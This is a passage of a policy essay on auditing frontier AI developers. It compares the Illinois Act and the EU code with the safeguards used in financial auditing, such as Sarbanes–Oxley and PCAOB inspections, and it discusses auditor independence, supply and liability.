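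A company can skip the outside tests if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. A company that skips the tests because it found no evaluator has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk. After release, signatories also give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to one with the fewest safeguards.

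These terms provide for evaluations but not audits, because nobody has to check whether the company followed its procedures. In Illinois, the auditor must examine the procedures but doesn't have to test the model. A developer that signs the code and operates in Illinois could end up with both kinds of evidence, though possibly from two outsiders who don't share their findings.

Congress is considering several bills on frontier AI but has passed none. The leading developers disagree about how much power an outsider should have. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's proposed federal framework could not block a release. Anthropic's proposal, which draws on aviation safety, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. The Illinois auditor can do neither. An adverse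 report from the auditor can embarrass a developer and help the Attorney General bring a case, but the model stays in use in the meantime.

California has considered regulating the auditors themselves. An early version of SB 813, from 2025, would have the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would give the developer some protection against lawsuits over harm the model caused. This protection would give developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, a more modest bill from the same year, would set up a public register of AI auditors and a channel for reporting misconduct. The register would make it easier to find out who audited what, but being on it would not show that an auditor is competent.

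### The concentration on catastrophes

The Illinois Act, the White House accord and the EU code's evaluation terms all focus on severe dangers and the controls against them. The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk would normally exclude a model that revealed a million patients' records, a hiring tool that rejected the same people everywhere, or a contractor that paid labellers less than the minimum wage.

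There is a reasonable case for this, because other laws already deal with privacy, discrimination and wages, and someone who suffers a loss can sue for compensation. But no court can compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic, so it makes sense to check the precautions against one beforehand.

The weakness in this argument is that those other laws are mostly enforced only after someone complains. An applicant rarely knows that software rejected them, and an author may never learn that a dataset contained their book. A labeller in Nairobi may not know which developer to complain about. Routine audits would help most where the people affected cannot see the problem, whether it concerns data, labour or weapons.

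Developers may also find safety audits easier to accept than audits of data or labour. An audit of safety procedures can embarrass a company, but an audit of its data could produce evidence for thousands of copyright claims, and an audit of its contractors could reveal unpaid wages. OpenAI and Anthropic's support for the Illinois bill is therefore weak evidence that they would welcome audits of everything on the 2020 list.

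### Who pays, and what Enron showed

Under the Illinois Act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. It cannot make payment depend on the result, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other. But a developer that dislikes this year's report can hire a different auditor next year. It could also sound out several firms first and hire the one it thinks most likely to miss a problem. If each of five firms independently has an 80 percent chance of finding a serious problem, the chance that at least one would miss it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent.

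Financial auditing has a long history of conflicts of interest. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Several of Enron's senior finance staff had worked at Andersen. When an Andersen partner, Carl Bass, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Andersen collapsed the following year after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction.

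Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Many of the current rules for auditors of US public companies come from it, and Illinois has adopted few of them for AI:

| Problem | Auditors of US public companies | AI auditors in Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires the auditor | A committee of independent directors | The developer |
| Selling other services to the client | The law bans most consulting | The law bans a "financial interest", without defining it |
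| Staff changing sides | A one-year wait before audit staff take certain senior jobs at the client | No waiting period |
| Long relationships | The lead partner changes every five years | No limit |
| Replacing an auditor | The company discloses the change and any recent disagreements | No disclosure |
| Checking the auditor's work | A public board inspects audit firms | No inspections |

Illinois could easily copy several of these rules. Requiring companies to disclose a change of auditor would discourage them from shopping for a lenient one, because readers could ask the dismissed firm for its account. Defining "financial interest" would settle whether the term includes consulting contracts or free tokens. New York City already bars anyone who helped to develop or distribute a hiring tool from auditing it, while the Illinois Act doesn't clearly stop a firm from auditing a framework it was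 paid to write.

Changing who pays auditors can greatly affect what they report. In Gujarat, India, factories ordinarily chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead had some factories audited by randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and faced random checks on their readings. Auditors under the ordinary system reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59 percent. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

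The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect was due to payment alone. Smoke readings are also easier for a second inspector to repeat than judgements about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that honest-looking reports can be badly wrong when the audited company chooses the auditor, and that a pooled fund with random assignment of auditors is worth trying.

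### A shortage of auditors

Random assignment requires a pool of qualified auditors, which hardly exists for frontier AI. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks and covered one subject. If ten developers each needed a yearly audit ten times as large, the work would take 2,700 person-weeks a year, or about 60 people working full time, which is far more than METR employs. The EU code's drafters seem to have foreseen this shortage, since the code makes an exception for companies that can't find an evaluator.

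*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, concludes that the state will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The career moves of the report's contributors illustrate how small the field is. One has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one a California state agency. The report discloses all three moves, and nothing suggests that they affected its contents. A strict ban on such moves would either shrink the pool of auditors further or drive people away from auditing.

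One way to increase the supply of auditors is to combine professions. Desai argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, and neither group can automatically do the other's work. The AICPA and AIUC recently announced a service that pairs a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Mixed teams seem more realistic than waiting for enough people to be trained in both fields.

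### Liability and inspection

A careless auditor currently risks little under the Illinois Act. The Act's fines apply to developers, it gives injured people no new right to sue, and it attaches no specific penalty to the lead auditor's signature. An audit firm can also limit its liability by contract, as EY did for its Apple report. By contrast, investors can sue a public company's auditor in some circumstances.

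Making AI auditors liable for every danger they miss would probably backfire. A nonprofit could not afford the insurance, and larger firms would narrow their audits until the conclusions meant little. Holding auditors liable only for false statements they make knowingly or recklessly would be easier to defend. That rule would have covered the worst allegations against Delve and its audit firms without punishing an honest team that failed to find a hidden flaw.

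Inspection can catch poor work before it harms anyone. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Sarbanes–Oxley created, inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its staff choose some completed audits, read the working papers and check whether the evidence supported the opinion. The board publishes many of its findings and can fine firms or bar them from auditing public companies.

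The board's inspectors found that auditors had lacked sufficient evidence in 46 percent of inspected audits in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. These figures overstate the rate across all audits because the inspectors deliberately pick many risky ones. They still show that two decades of inspection have not made financial audits reliable, though the public would know much less about the failures without inspections.

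Inspectors can also be compromised. KPMG recruited former employees of the board, and some of its staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. They then went back over those audits to improve the paperwork. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and cheating in internal exams.

An inspection body for AI audits would at first have fewer standards to check against than one for financial audits, because AI auditors have few agreed criteria for how much testing is enough. Inspectors could begin with simpler questions, such as whether the auditor chose its own sample, spoke to staff without managers present and looked for missing records. To answer these, they would need the auditor's working papers. Financial auditors must keep theirs for seven years. The Illinois Act requires only the developer to keep records, which include the final report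 but not the auditor's notes.
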